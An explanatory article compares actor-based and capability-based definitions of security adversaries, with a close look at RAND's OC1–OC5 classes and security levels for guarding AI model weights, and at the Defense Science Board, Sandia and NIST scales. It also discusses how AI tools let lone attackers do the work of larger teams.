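# Defining security adversaries by capability and resources instead of actor type

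## What is the difference between defining an attacker by type and by capability?

In computer security, an adversary definition describes the attacker that a system must withstand. Organisations need one because no system can resist every attacker. Measures that stop a teenage hobbyist may barely delay an intelligence service, and stopping the intelligence service would cost more than most owners can justify. Some definitions name a type of attacker, such as a criminal, an insider or a foreign state. Others list the attacker's capabilities and resources, such as skill, people, time, money and access to the target. For a long time, it made little practical difference which kind a defender used. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to change this, because one person with a capable model can now do some of the work that used to take a team.

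### Threat models and security tiers

Defenders usually begin with a threat model, a reasoned account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and what stands in their way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *threat modeling* as a kind of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and defending sides of a thing, such as a single piece of data or a whole system. A hospital's threat model for its patient records might list extortion gangs and curious staff. The two call for different protection because the staff already have a login.

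Much of the difference between weak and strong attackers is in which software flaws they can use. A vulnerability is such a flaw, and an exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect the owner did not allow. Once a vendor knows of a vulnerability, it can issue a fix, and defenders who install fixes promptly shut out attackers who rely on those flaws. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Prompt updating does not stop attacks that use a zero-day, so a defender who expects one needs other barriers to protect the system if the vulnerable software is compromised.

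A security tier pairs a level of protection with a level of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out five tiers for AI developers. A system at the second tier should stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals, and a system at the fifth should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Tiers help a defender choose protective measures. RAND listed 38 routes by which someone could steal an AI model and asked experts to rate each route's feasibility for five classes of attacker from 1 to 5. It then assigned the defence against each route to the lowest tier whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that route. Eight routes were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for the stronger ones, so a system built to stop only the weaker classes doesn't need defences against those eight.

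A tier also determines how hard a tester should try. At its third level, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, while the second level requires only external reviews. The same question arises when developers test whether an AI model could help an attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) asks whether a test should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

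Companies can also use fixed capability levels to tell outsiders what a system can withstand. They keep much of their security planning private, for good reason, so regulators and customers have little to judge it by. General frameworks such as NIST's have moved away from fixed levels and leave each organisation to set its own requirements. RAND objects that organisations can then reach very different ideas of what robust security means, which matters much more when the public bears the loss than when only the organisation's own money is at stake. RAND also concedes that fixed levels may lead a security team to attend to the list and neglect its own organisation's particular needs.

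### Names and attributes

An actor-based definition describes who the attacker is, while a capability-based definition describes what they can do or spend. In a white paper from around 2010, *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of the US non-profit MITRE graded adversaries on five levels and described each level both ways. Their table of typical actors lists government entities, patriotic hacker groups, sophisticated terrorist groups and professional criminal enterprises at level 3. Their table of capabilities describes a level 3 adversary as having moderate resources, expertise and opportunities, enough for several successful attacks.

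The second description doesn't name a type of attacker, but it is still imprecise because it leaves "moderate" undefined. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they also often leave phrases such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" unexplained. The developer Magic's 2024 policy was more specific. It described a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. A tester can recruit someone with that ability and give them the same time and budget, but can't do the same for "terrorists", a label OpenAI used in the April 2025 version of its framework. Zhang argues that even a partial description, unlike a bare category, gives testers something to calibrate against.

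Zhang proposes grading an attacker on technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, without reference to identity or affiliation. Each attribute has four or five grades. Money runs from under $1,000 to more than $10 million, and time from under a day to more than six months. In his example, a small cell of home-grown extremists might have little money or infrastructure but a lot of knowledge and patience. A single overall grade would lose that combination. RAND knowingly accepted this loss when it combined funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one scale, because a rough common scale lets people compare attackers at all. A laboratory designing one experiment can use six grades, but a company telling a government how well it guards its systems probably wants one. Zhang's scheme is new, and its usefulness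 in real release decisions has yet to be shown.

Most scales mix actor names with attributes. RAND's five classes of attack operation, OC1 to OC5, have titles such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", but RAND treats these titles as intuitive examples and gives precedence to its written definitions of people, time, budget and access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names "the world's most cyber-capable institutions" as its adversary, then specifies extensive resources, state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that RAND's classes grade operations, not organisations, but adds that they map easily onto types of actor. A capable hacker group that puts little effort into a target therefore belongs in a lower class for that attack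 than for its best work.

### Reading capability off identity

An attacker's capability, intent and access are easy to confuse. Capability is what the attacker can do with the skill, people, money, time and tools available. Intent is what the attacker wants and how much cost or exposure they will accept to get it. Access is the foothold the attacker has before the attack starts, such as a staff badge or a supplier's login.

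Bodeau and colleagues give an example in which these properties have different scores. They rate an adversary's capability (which includes opportunity), intent and "targeting", which is how narrowly and persistently it pursues one organisation. An extremist group that wants to disrupt critical infrastructure scores 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. One organisation might reasonably use the highest score and prepare for a level 5 adversary, while another might use the lowest and prepare for level 3. The label "extremist" doesn't show which level an organisation has chosen.

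Actor labels are useful all the same, because defenders seldom get to observe capability directly. Bodeau and colleagues remark that organisations generally lack current and well-founded intelligence on threats, and at best know what they or their peers have already seen. Identity is easier to guess. A bank expects thieves, and a defence contractor has a fair idea which governments want its designs. From there the reasoning runs in steps:

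1. This organisation attracts criminals.
2. Criminals have so far had a certain range of skill, staff and money.
3. The next criminals will fall in about the same range.
4. Protection that is adequate for that range is adequate for criminals.

The argument depends on step 3, which was a fair assumption because skill, staff and money used to come together inside organisations. Finding zero-days took time and paid specialists, and an employer who could afford one specialist could often afford several, along with their equipment. Zhang makes the related point that a larger organisation can divide its labour, keep going after a failure, retain what it learns and pursue several lines of work at once, which a lone actor cannot do however talented. A defender could therefore estimate a group's size and wealth from its type, and use those to estimate what it could do.

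Investigators also inferred an attacker's type from its capability. In the essay *Two Dudes and a GPU*, the founder of the security company Nebulock recalls a rough rule that sophisticated results implied sophisticated operators. A disciplined, well-built intrusion suggested that the attacker had time, talent or a sponsor, which narrowed the list of suspects. He thinks the rule no longer holds because an operator can now rent part of the skill.

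AI weakens the link between skilled labour and organisations, because an attacker who employs no specialists can get some of a specialist's output from a model. Anthropic (2026), in a September report on misuse of its Claude models, claimed that AI had collapsed the "labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The report described a hacktivist, financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly concluded in January that traditional assumptions tying an attacker's sophistication to the complexity of the attack no longer hold.

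These claims need some discounting because Anthropic sees misuse of its own models and chooses which cases to publish. Its report is good evidence that such campaigns happen but weak evidence of how common they are. The more cautious *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that AI tools lower the skill an attack requires, but it describes progress as uneven and says that tests in controlled settings reveal little about real attacks. For instance, models that do well when they can read a program's source code do not reliably do as well when they cannot.

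An attacker's type remains a reasonable guide to intent, and often to access, even though it is no longer a good guide to skill. A chatbot subscription does not give someone an employee's access or a government's legal protection, and extortion gangs still want money. Capability-based definitions can also mislead if they measure only skill. A separate Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts it had banned over malicious cyber activity found patterns that challenge the habit of judging an attacker's risk by technical sophistication or range of techniques.

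### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 20 of the world's 1,000 criminal groups can find and use zero-days. A company adopts a tier called "secure against criminals". Its engineers look at what criminals usually do, assume attackers won't have zero-days, and build the system for that. The system fails against those 20 groups, and the company may reasonably accept that.

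AI tools then improve, and 200 of the same 1,000 groups can find and use zero-days, so the system now fails against one group in five. The criminal category still has the same members, and neither the company's controls nor the name of the tier has changed.

The change is worse than tenfold odds suggest if several groups attack. RAND makes the general point that when many attackers of a class try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single operation. If ten of the 1,000 groups, picked at random, attack the company, the chance that at least one of them has zero-days is

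1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

before the change, and

1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

after it. The company has gone from probably safe to probably breached. The arithmetic assumes that every group able to use a zero-day is willing to spend one on this company, which is too pessimistic for a small firm and perhaps not for a large one.

If the company had instead written its tier as "secure against any attacker without zero-days", the claim would be as true after the change as before. The company would be no safer, since the same 200 groups could still get in. But anyone reading the tier would know to check how many groups have zero-days this year, and would find that the number has risen from 20 to 200. A capability-based definition fixes the attackers' abilities, while the set of attackers who have them can change. The defender still needs to know who can do what, but can update that estimate without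 rewriting the tier. An actor-based definition fixes the set of attackers instead, so the tier can become false as they gain new abilities.

### Model weights

AI developers have a particular reason to care about this. Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into producing its weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds to any input. In 2024 RAND cited estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and can do so without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. If the developer has already published the weights, as with an open-weight model, guarding any one copy no longer prevents this.

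The people who might want a frontier model's weights range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, and a developer cannot sensibly guard everything against the strongest of them. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five security levels from weights to research know-how. They ask what security a developer would need to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. They expect the top two levels to reshape how a company works, with isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. A developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its research know-how at level 2 if it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

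Many developers have published policies that require stronger security for more dangerous models. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often define their security levels by the threat actors the model should be secured against. A developer that commits to stopping "cybercriminals" is in the same position as the company in the worked example.

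## How do RAND's OC1–OC5 levels define an attacker?

RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale classifies an attack by comparing it with what an imagined team could do. An attack is OC3, the middle level, if it exceeds OC2 but is at most roughly what ten experienced security professionals could do in several months with up to $1 million. RAND published the five definitions in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in July 2026.

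| Class and title | People | Skill | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | None |
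| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | None for outside groups; insiders have significant access but much less of everything else |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not specified |
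| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | The same professions, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state resources | Developed over decades |

Infrastructure means the servers, accounts and attack tools that exist before the operation starts. The budget covers only spending on the specific operation, so a higher level can have less to spend per person. If "several months" means five, an OC3 operation can spend $20,000 per person per month, while an OC4 operation can spend only about $8,000. The OC4 operation is still stronger, because it has people from more professions and uses tools its employer paid for long ago. RAND similarly notes that a state that maintains a stock of capabilities pays far less for one more operation than it paid to build the stock. A defender who looked only at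 an operation's budget would therefore underrate state attackers.

The budget that RAND assigns to each class rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so on money alone, operations with budgets of $20 million and $900 million both count as OC5. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and an operation just above a threshold may differ little from one just below it.

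The definitions compare whole operations with what a reference team could do, so an attacker doesn't need as many people as the team to qualify for a level. One person who achieved what ten professionals achieve in several months would be running an OC3 operation. The scale can therefore include a lone attacker with a capable AI model, although the definitions don't specify which tools the ten professionals have.

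### Titles and definitions

RAND's descriptions of the classes take precedence over their titles, so resources define each class and the actors listed with it are examples. For OC3, these are well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

RAND gives many individual professional hackers as an example of OC2. If AI let most of them work like ten-person teams, their attacks would belong in OC3. RAND would then need a new example for OC2, but the definition could stay the same.

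The titles of the OC levels are easier to repeat than their descriptions. RAND defines its third security level, SL3, as a system that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3)". A reader who doesn't look up OC3 on the scale gets an actor-based definition and misses the ten people and $1 million in the description.

### Operations and actors

RAND's levels classify operations, so one attacker's operations can fall into several levels. An indiscriminate attack on many targets counts as OC1, even when experienced hackers carry it out. A capable group's low-priority work counts as OC2. A leading state's routine operations are OC4, and its highest-priority operations are OC5. RAND estimates that the top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it counts only a handful of operations as OC5. It cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231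 cyber operations in 2011 as a guide to the volume of state activity.

A company that fears a foreign intelligence service therefore has to estimate how much effort that service would put into attacking it, because the company cannot tell from the service's identity alone whether to prepare for OC4 or OC5.

Later users have tended to turn the classes back into types of attacker. Zhang, who wants to replace actor labels with attributes, describes RAND's classes as a way to distinguish between "adversary groups". Google DeepMind does something similar in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It recommends its own security level 2 for models that reach a first threshold of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, reasoning that the low- to medium-resourced actors whom such a model would help most are unlikely to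 threaten its weights "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". This holds only while the tools available to actors with modest resources do not let them mount OC3 operations.

RAND's researchers have not always separated capability from actor type. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded their interview notes, they described OC4 as "state-supported or advanced actors" and OC5 as "nation-state attacks". One of the three main questions at their expert workshop was which actors could compromise an AI developer's know-how.

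*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, shows why the actor reading is so convenient. It estimates the yearly harm from a kind of attack using four quantities:

- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* sorts attackers into classes in order to count them. It defines an "OC3 actor" as one that would perform at most OC3-level operations.

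The conversion is transparent and reasonable, but it makes an actor's class depend on its best work, so someone has to revise the class whenever the actor improves. The SaferAI team also dropped scenarios it considered unrealistic, such as attacks on critical infrastructure by OC1 actors, whom it describes as hobby hackers and considers generally unable to carry them out. If a hobbyist with a strong AI model did disrupt a small water utility, someone grading operations would place the attack in whichever class matched its capability, while someone grading actors by their past work would look for it among the OC1 scenarios and find that the team had excluded it.

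The team did test a narrower version of this possibility by modelling OC3 ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and OC4 sabotage of small and large facilities, to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended targets.

### How the classes produce security levels

To match protections to the classes, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four had worked at such companies before. The others were six national security officials, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats.

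Attackers had demonstrably used most of the 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights, in real attacks. The researchers also accepted a route without public evidence if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that remain secret.

Each feasibility score, from 1 to 5, roughly represents the chance that a single operation of a given class could carry out the attack in the real world. RAND set some conditions so that all the experts were answering the same question:

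- The victim is an average technology company with only the commonplace protections of SL1, the lowest security level. If the attack consists of defeating a particular defence, the company has that defence.
- An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.
- The score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack.
- The score reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, as well as whether it could.

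Because of the third condition, a class's scores may not match any real attacker. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, for example, so its scores can combine a gang's tools with an employee's access. RAND still groups the two because defending against them takes a similar level of investment, and it puts the measures for both into SL3.

Including willingness makes the scores harder to interpret as measures of capability. A score of 1 may mean that attackers of that class can't use a route, or that they could but wouldn't think it worth the risk. These cases call for different responses from a defender, because an unwilling attacker may change its mind in a crisis, while an incapable one first has to acquire the means it lacks.

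To set the scores, RAND asked experts for their own estimates, then for comments on provisional scores, and finally discussed the scores with them at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published figures are rounded, and RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion because some experts gave only ranges or remarks. The researchers disregarded any estimate that documented attacks contradicted.

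Under RAND's rule, defences against an attack route start at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that route. In a hypothetical case where a route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, defences against it would start at SL3.

RAND's definitions can outlast its lists of measures, which depend on scores from 2024. RAND warns that these scores estimate "current feasibility" and that some might change substantially over time. If better tools raised the invented OC2 score from 1 to 2, the rule would move the defences down to SL2. OC2 would still mean one capable person with several weeks and $10,000, and SL2 would still mean protection against most attacks by such a person. But a company that had built its system from the old list of measures would no longer have that protection.

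The rule is cautious, because even a score of 2 is enough to require a defence. It is also sensitive near the boundary, where a shift in expert opinion from about 1.4 to about 1.6 would change the rounded score from 1 to 2 and could move the defence by a whole level.

Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how measures work together and the need for several barriers in case one fails. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND explains that SL4 needs four because attackers at that level may have many zero-days and other capabilities years ahead of public knowledge.

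RAND also makes weaker claims for higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attacks, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most OC4 attacks. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 attacks, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible for the time being. It presents its lists of measures as estimated minimums, not a complete standard.

A developer can adopt RAND's security levels without adopting its lists of concrete measures. Google DeepMind says its own security levels follow the goals and principles of RAND's levels, not the measures. This lets the company update its protections as attackers improve, but gives outsiders less to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls the company's phrase "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" vague.

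### One scale for several resources

A single scale works best when an attacker's resources rise together. RAND's classes are monotonic, meaning each includes the capacities of all the classes below it, but a real attacker can be strong in one resource and weak in another. For example, a capable professional who works alone, has $300,000 and spends a year on one target would seem to fit OC2 by number of people, OC3 by money and OC4 by time.

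RAND advises readers to choose the class that best fits the operation and to adjust their protection where the details differ. OC3 is probably the best fit for the lone attacker, whose twelve months of work far exceed OC2's several weeks but fall far short of the fifty or so person-months of an OC3 team. Two analysts could still follow RAND's advice and reach different answers, particularly if they disagreed about how far money can make up for a lack of colleagues.

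The monotonic scale also fits poorly with scores that include willingness. An intelligence service may refuse to use a noisy or violent method that a gang would try, because exposure would harm the service more. The service has more capacity but less willingness, and a single class number can't represent both.

A single scale like OC1–OC5 is much easier to build security levels on. Because the levels are ordered, an organisation can put one level's protections in place before it starts on the next. Zhang's alternative has six attributes with at least four grades each, which allows at least 4,096 attacker profiles. Most pairs of profiles have no obvious order, since one attacker may be richer and the other more patient.

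### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

RAND reports that the experts agreed significantly more on which attacks are feasible for OC1–OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied relatively little on conventional digital attacks, but widely on attackers' direct access to large numbers of zero-days and on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a device's electromagnetic emissions.

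Experts disagreed even more about how to stop the strongest attackers. Most agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and their differences over SL3 were mainly about details. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL5 list is therefore more of a compromise than a consensus.

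Secrecy probably explains much of the disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts who didn't know about those attacks had to reason from the few that were public. RAND concludes that analyzing only detected operations would underestimate how feasible and how common advanced attacks are.

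Professional background also seems to affect judgements. In the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while experts from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential for defending against states.

The experts' agreement on OC1–OC3 is reassuring only about what small, modestly funded teams could do with the tools of 2024. If AI changes what such teams can do, someone will have to ask the experts again.

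### Applying the same classes to research know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the 2024 classes to study the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in a document, on a screen or in a researcher's memory. Some insights can be explained in a few sentences.

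The researchers drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The rest took part remotely. They identified 44 attack vectors, and say that 38 come from the earlier report and six are new. The new ones include drawing secrets out of employees in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

The scoring appears to have changed between 2024 and 2026. In one account of their method, the researchers say that experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether each attack was feasible, and that they combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A 3 in 2024 meant a middling chance that the attack would work, whereas a 3 in 2026 probably means that about half the experts thought it feasible. An attack that every expert thought barely feasible could score 5 by the new method and 2 by the old one. The report also describes the exercise as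 following the 2024 method, so readers could easily assume that the two sets of scores measure the same thing.

The researchers then compared the perceived strength of the attackers with that of the defences at each level, and used the gaps to find levels that were too weak or too strong. They also weighed the cost of protection, which seems to have loosened the 2024 rule. Experts judged attacks involving former employees to be feasible even for OC1 attackers, so a strict reading of the rule would put defences against them at the first level, but formal exit procedures for departing staff first appear at the second.

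The experts also thought that an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and staff who fall for a deception. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes and take little skill. The OC scale is less informative about them, because an amateur and an intelligence service can both exploit a talkative researcher.

The unchanged definitions also fit insights less well than weights. For OC1–OC3, they describe outside attackers' skill only in terms of information security. Human intelligence, which means recruiting and manipulating people, appears only from OC4 upwards. Yet the workshop participants consistently ranked it as the most serious threat to insights. A persuasive fraudster with no computer skills and a $1,000 budget might learn more at a conference dinner than an OC2 hacker would in several weeks, but none of the three lower definitions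 describes that person well.

Keeping the same definitions lets a developer compare its protection for weights with its protection for insights, because both refer to the same attackers. Policies that cite OC3 also keep their meaning, which they would lose if RAND moved the boundaries every two years. Participants could propose refinements to the classes, but the published definitions did not change.

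The feasibility judgements became dated more quickly than the definitions. The experts formed them around the May 2025 workshop, and RAND published the report fourteen months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that their assessments will need revisiting as capabilities advance. Until then, the judgement of what one capable person can do in several weeks with $10,000 largely reflects the AI tools of spring 2025.

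## How do US defence and risk-assessment scales grade attackers?

In 2012 and 2013, before RAND defined its five classes, a Pentagon advisory board, an Energy Department laboratory and the standards institute NIST each published a scale for grading attackers. The board graded them by what they can do with software vulnerabilities, the laboratory mainly by their people, knowledge, time and access, and NIST by how capable, determined and focused they are. All three scales predate AI models that can do skilled work for an attacker, and a lone attacker with a strong model can get a very different grade on each.

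### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) came out of an 18-month study of whether US military systems could keep working under cyber attack. The board gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, and its task force of 24 heard more than 50 briefings from officials and practitioners. The task force ranked attackers by skill and breadth of resources in six tiers, which form three pairs:

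- Tiers I and II mainly exploit vulnerabilities that are already known.
- Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new vulnerabilities.
- Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating vulnerabilities, even in strongly protected systems.

Creating a vulnerability means getting a flaw into a product, before or after the customer receives it, so the attacker does not need to find one.

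| Tier | What the attacker can do | Actors in the definition | The task force's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Use malicious programs, and plans for using them, that other people developed | None, though the text adds the nickname "script kiddies" | Deceptive e-mails from unknown senders |
| II | Build its own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities | None | Deceptive e-mails that seem to come from someone the victim knows |
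| III | Discover and use malicious code that is not yet known, and steal data to sell | Criminals, by implication | None |
| IV | Discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits in organised, well-funded professional teams | Criminals or states | Flame, a complex virus disclosed in 2012 |
| V | Create vulnerabilities by influencing commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | States | Altered hardware in a target's systems |
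| VI | Combine cyber operations with all its military and intelligence capabilities, and do so at scale | States | Soviet alteration of typewriters in US diplomatic buildings |

The definitions of Tiers I and II describe only abilities, but those from Tier III upwards also describe the attackers themselves. A Tier III attacker steals personal and corporate data to sell to "other criminal elements", so a lone activist who could find new vulnerabilities but had no interest in money would have the tier's main ability without fitting its description. Tier V includes only states, so it excludes a large software supplier that could plant a flaw in its own product, although this is the ability that sets the tier apart. In 2013 the Defense Science Board thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had Tier V and VI capabilities.

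The task force's summary groups Tier II with Tier I because attackers in both tiers use known vulnerabilities. The report's chapter on the threat instead separates attackers who rely on other people's code from those who write their own tools or find new vulnerabilities, which would put Tier II attackers in the middle group.

The difference matters more now that AI models can write code. Attackers could already buy good tools in 2012, when attack kits costing between $40 and $4,000 let almost anyone exploit a known vulnerability that the victim had not fixed. The task force acknowledged that low-tier attackers could use very sophisticated tools developed by others, but still ranked them by what they could make themselves. If a model writes a new program on a novice's instructions, the definitions don't settle whether the novice developed the program or relied on someone else. Counting the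 model's output as the attacker's own is more useful to a defender, because the right defence depends on whether the vulnerabilities the attacker exploits are known, newly discovered or planted.

### Defence by tier, deterrence by actor

The Defense Science Board recommended a different strategy for each pair of tiers. Ordinary defences, properly carried out, can hold off attackers in Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the defender needs to fix known vulnerabilities and also take measures such as limiting the damage after a successful attack. The task force thought full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible and added deterrence, the threat of retaliation.

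It judged that protecting every military system against the top tiers was neither feasible nor affordable. It recommended choosing a small part of the force for the strongest protection, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and keeping it separate from the rest.

A defender can choose defences based on an attacker's capability tier alone, but a government that relies on deterrence also needs to know who the attackers are. The task force expected deterrence to remain viable only because the few attackers at Tiers V and VI were states with a great deal to lose, and because the United States was confident that it could trace an attack that threatened the country's existence. It did not expect to deter terrorist organisations or "lone wolves", so it relied on defences against them. If terrorists acquired top-tier capabilities, neither approach would work well. AI seems unlikely to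 give them those capabilities soon, since planting flaws in other people's products takes access and organisation that a model doesn't provide.

More likely, attackers whom nobody can deter will move from Tier I or II to Tier III. An organisation that had relied on installing updates promptly to stop them would then need ways to detect and contain intruders.

The task force had already noted that states may use non-state groups as proxies, which gives middle-tier groups access to higher-tier capabilities and blurs the distinctions between tiers. AI has a similar effect but with less control over who benefits, because a state chooses its proxies, whereas an AI company sells access to the public or publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

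### Sandia's generic threat matrix

In 2007, Sandia National Laboratories published the generic threat matrix, a scale that does not use actor names. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) explains the matrix's use in a Department of Homeland Security programme that assesses the security of civilian federal agencies. The programme covers many agencies each year and needs different analysts to rate the same attacker the same way.

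The Sandia team thought that labels such as "hackers", "nation states" and "organized crime" reinforce an analyst's preconceptions about motives and resources and make it harder to understand capability. The matrix replaces these labels with eight numbered levels, of which Level 1 is the most dangerous. Analysts assign an attacker to a level based on its attributes, which fall into two families.

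Commitment attributes describe how willing the attacker is to pursue its goal:

- intensity, meaning how far it will go and what it will risk
- stealth, meaning how well it can keep its goal, structure and activities secret
- time, meaning how long it can spend preparing an attack

Resource attributes describe how able it is:

- technical personnel, meaning the members who can build and use its weapons
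- knowledge, with separate grades for computer systems and physical systems
- access, meaning its ability to get a member inside a restricted system

Some grades are words and others are rough numbers. Personnel, for example, is graded in steps such as "ones", "tens" and "hundreds". Only people with relevant technical skills are included, so an organisation of a thousand might count as fifty. The analyst picks the nearest level, and the designers spaced the levels widely so that an attacker would rarely be equally close to two.

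Mateski and colleagues accept that a weak attacker at Level 8 may achieve the same thing as a strong one at Level 1 through an unprotected vulnerability, good timing or luck. The level describes what an attacker can achieve through its own capability.

The Sandia team removed the names of actor types but kept assumptions about them. The team says that no two attributes inherently depend on each other, then describes several dependencies. It says attackers with more technical staff necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access. It also says attackers with only a few technical members won't have high knowledge, because they have little capacity to share information or run research, or high intensity, because they are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. Lone extremists have contradicted the last assumption, without help from AI, by carrying out attacks in which they expected to die.

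AI makes the assumption about knowledge harder to defend. A model can supply some of the research and instruction that a lone attacker once lacked, but under two of Sandia's rules this doesn't raise the attacker's level. Sandia doesn't count proficiency "found or purchased outside the threat organization" as knowledge, and it treats funding, equipment and technology only as multipliers, which strengthen an attacker without changing its level.

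An analyst who followed Sandia's rules would underrate a lone attacker who mounts an OC3 operation with an AI model's help. The analyst would count one technical member and only the knowledge the attacker had before using the model, which would place the attacker near the bottom of the scale.

Sandia had sensible reasons for leaving money and purchases out of the levels. The value of money changes over time, and a budget is hard to translate into capability. Buying skill can also reveal something about the plan to outsiders, and Mateski and colleagues note that it may lower an attacker's stealth. An attacker who uses an AI company's model runs the same risk if the company watches for misuse, but one who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids it.

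The same problem affects how analysts infer an attacker's attributes after an attack. Mateski and colleagues propose estimating them from incident records. For example, analysts can judge the attacker's technical personnel and knowledge partly by whether antivirus companies already recognised the malware. Unfamiliar malware is a weaker sign of skilled staff now that an AI model can write it.

### NIST's capability, intent and targeting scales

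NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1, 2012) is for US federal agencies, though other organisations may use it voluntarily. A working group of civil, defence and intelligence officials developed it. NIST lets organisations decide how formal an assessment should be, and offers its scales as starting points to adapt.

The guide keeps the type of attacker and the attacker's capability apart. Its list of adversarial sources has four headings:

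- individuals, who may be outsiders, insiders, trusted insiders or privileged insiders
- groups, either ad hoc or established
- organisations, such as competitors, suppliers, partners and customers
- nation-states

NIST's list of threat sources has no category for criminals or terrorists. It classifies attackers mostly by how organised they are and how they are connected to the victim, which helps an assessor judge their access. The list also covers staff mistakes, equipment failures and natural disasters, which NIST grades only by their range of effects.

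The assessor lists each adversary in a register and grades its capability, intent and targeting separately, each on a five-level scale from Very Low to Very High. A nation-state can score Moderate for capability while an individual scores High.

| Scale | Very Low | Very High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Has "very limited resources, expertise, and opportunities to support a successful attack" | Has "a very sophisticated level of expertise", ample resources, and the ability to generate opportunities for "multiple successful, continuous, and coordinated attacks" |
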